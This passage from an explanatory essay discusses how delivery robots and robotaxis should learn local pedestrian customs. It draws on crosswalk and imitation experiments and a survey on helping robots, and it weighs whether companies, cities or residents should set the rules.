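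Their own experiment shows both the strength and the limits of this approach. Within months of the city marking the crosswalk, the share of first cars that stopped rose from 3% to 55%. But drivers still stopped closer to Black pedestrians, because they kept some discretion over where to stop. A code for machines would leave similar gaps because it can't list every situation. Visitors, small children and many others will never read it, and if each city wrote its own, even regular travellers would struggle to keep track of the differences.

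The three answers suit different parts of an encounter. Local custom should determine which side a machine passes on and how it queues, because there is no benefit in doing otherwise. A stated code is better for anything that could disadvantage a particular group, such as whom a car stops for and how far away from them it stops. Deference is a sensible default when it is unclear who goes first, provided the robot can keep its place in a queue and eventually take its turn.

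### Machines that change the customs they learn

A software update can change overnight how a whole fleet behaves in thousands of encounters a day, whereas a rude pedestrian affects only the people on one street. If people adapt to the machines, engineers who later record "local custom" will partly be recording the effects of their own earlier decisions.

Suppose human drivers stop at a crosswalk 52% of the time, and one car in ten is a robotaxi. About 57% of all cars will stop if the robotaxis always do, and about 47% if they never do. If a company retrains its robotaxis on this traffic to do whatever most cars do, they will keep whichever habit they started with. Leaving its own cars out of the data would help only until human drivers begin to copy them.

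People copy one another. Terwilliger and colleagues filmed 22 pedestrians in a row walking around two actors who stood silently face to face. Then a group of three walked between the actors, and most of the next 19 people did too. Across the whole experiment, the odds of walking through were about 2.8 times as high if somebody else had done so in the previous five seconds, even after the researchers adjusted for crowding. A robot that cuts through a conversation might lead people to do the same, though the experiment didn't test whether people follow robots.

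Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, tested whether watching friendly encounters changes what people think they owe a robot. They randomly assigned 210 American participants to watch animated street scenes, set in 2050, in which people helped people, people helped robots or robots helped people. The helper warned of an oncoming car, pointed out a closed road or picked up misplaced trash. Participants rated how strongly the norm required such help, from −10 (prohibited) to 10 (required), before and after watching. Then they rated their own duty to help in similar scenes:

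| What participants watched | Norm rating before | Norm rating after | Own duty to help a robot | Own duty to help a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots helping people | 2.58 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| People helping robots | 3.19 | 4.72 | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| People helping people | 4.01 | 6.99 | 1.58 | 4.49 |

The norm ratings rose in every group, but no group watched neutral scenes, so some of the rise may come from answering the same question twice. The difference in how obliged participants felt to help is better evidence. Participants who had seen robots help people felt almost as obliged to help a robot as a person, while seeing people help robots had much less effect. Chi and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity. Participants who knew delivery robots better tended to think them more socially capable and so felt less obliged to help, which suggests that goodwill could fade as robots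 become common.

All of this evidence comes from what people said about animations, and it concerns help rather than who goes first. It also raises the awkward possibility that a company could have its robots do small favours in public so that passers-by will free them from snow without pay.

Field evidence of changed habits covers only how people behave around the machines. Street workers in Seoul learned to make room for delivery robots, and pedestrians in Michigan kept right more consistently around Johnson and Kuipers' wheelchair. Neither study measured whether these people later treated one another differently too. Researchers could test this by filming the same sidewalk before a fleet arrives and again a year later, and analysing only the encounters without a robot.

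### Who decides?

At present the company decides most of what the machine learns, since its engineers set the penalties and choose the recordings. They know the machine best and can correct a mistake within days. But the company earns its money from customers, and it loses nothing when a bystander has to step aside, unless that person complains.

A city answers to both groups and can withdraw a permit, but it usually hears about a software change only after people have noticed it on the street. It could require companies to announce any update that affects yielding or distance, and to try it in one district first. Officials could then compare that district with those still using the old version.

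People on the street know best what bothers them, but complaints and opt-in surveys miss many of them. A city could instead stop every twentieth passer-by where robots operate, show them short clips of a robot waiting, asking to pass or squeezing past, and ask which of these they would accept. Blind people could listen to the robot's signals and walk past it instead of watching clips.

Even a good random sample can include too few people from a small group to learn much about them. If 3% of passers-by use a wheelchair, a sample of 200 will include about six wheelchair users. The city would have to recruit them separately, along with people who have started taking another route to avoid the robots. It also shouldn't put everything to a vote, because a majority that can easily step around a robot may not mind one waiting on a ramp. The council could set the rules that protect particular groups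 itself, such as keeping ramps clear and yielding equally to everyone, and let the people of each neighbourhood choose whether a robot there should beep, speak or wait in silence.
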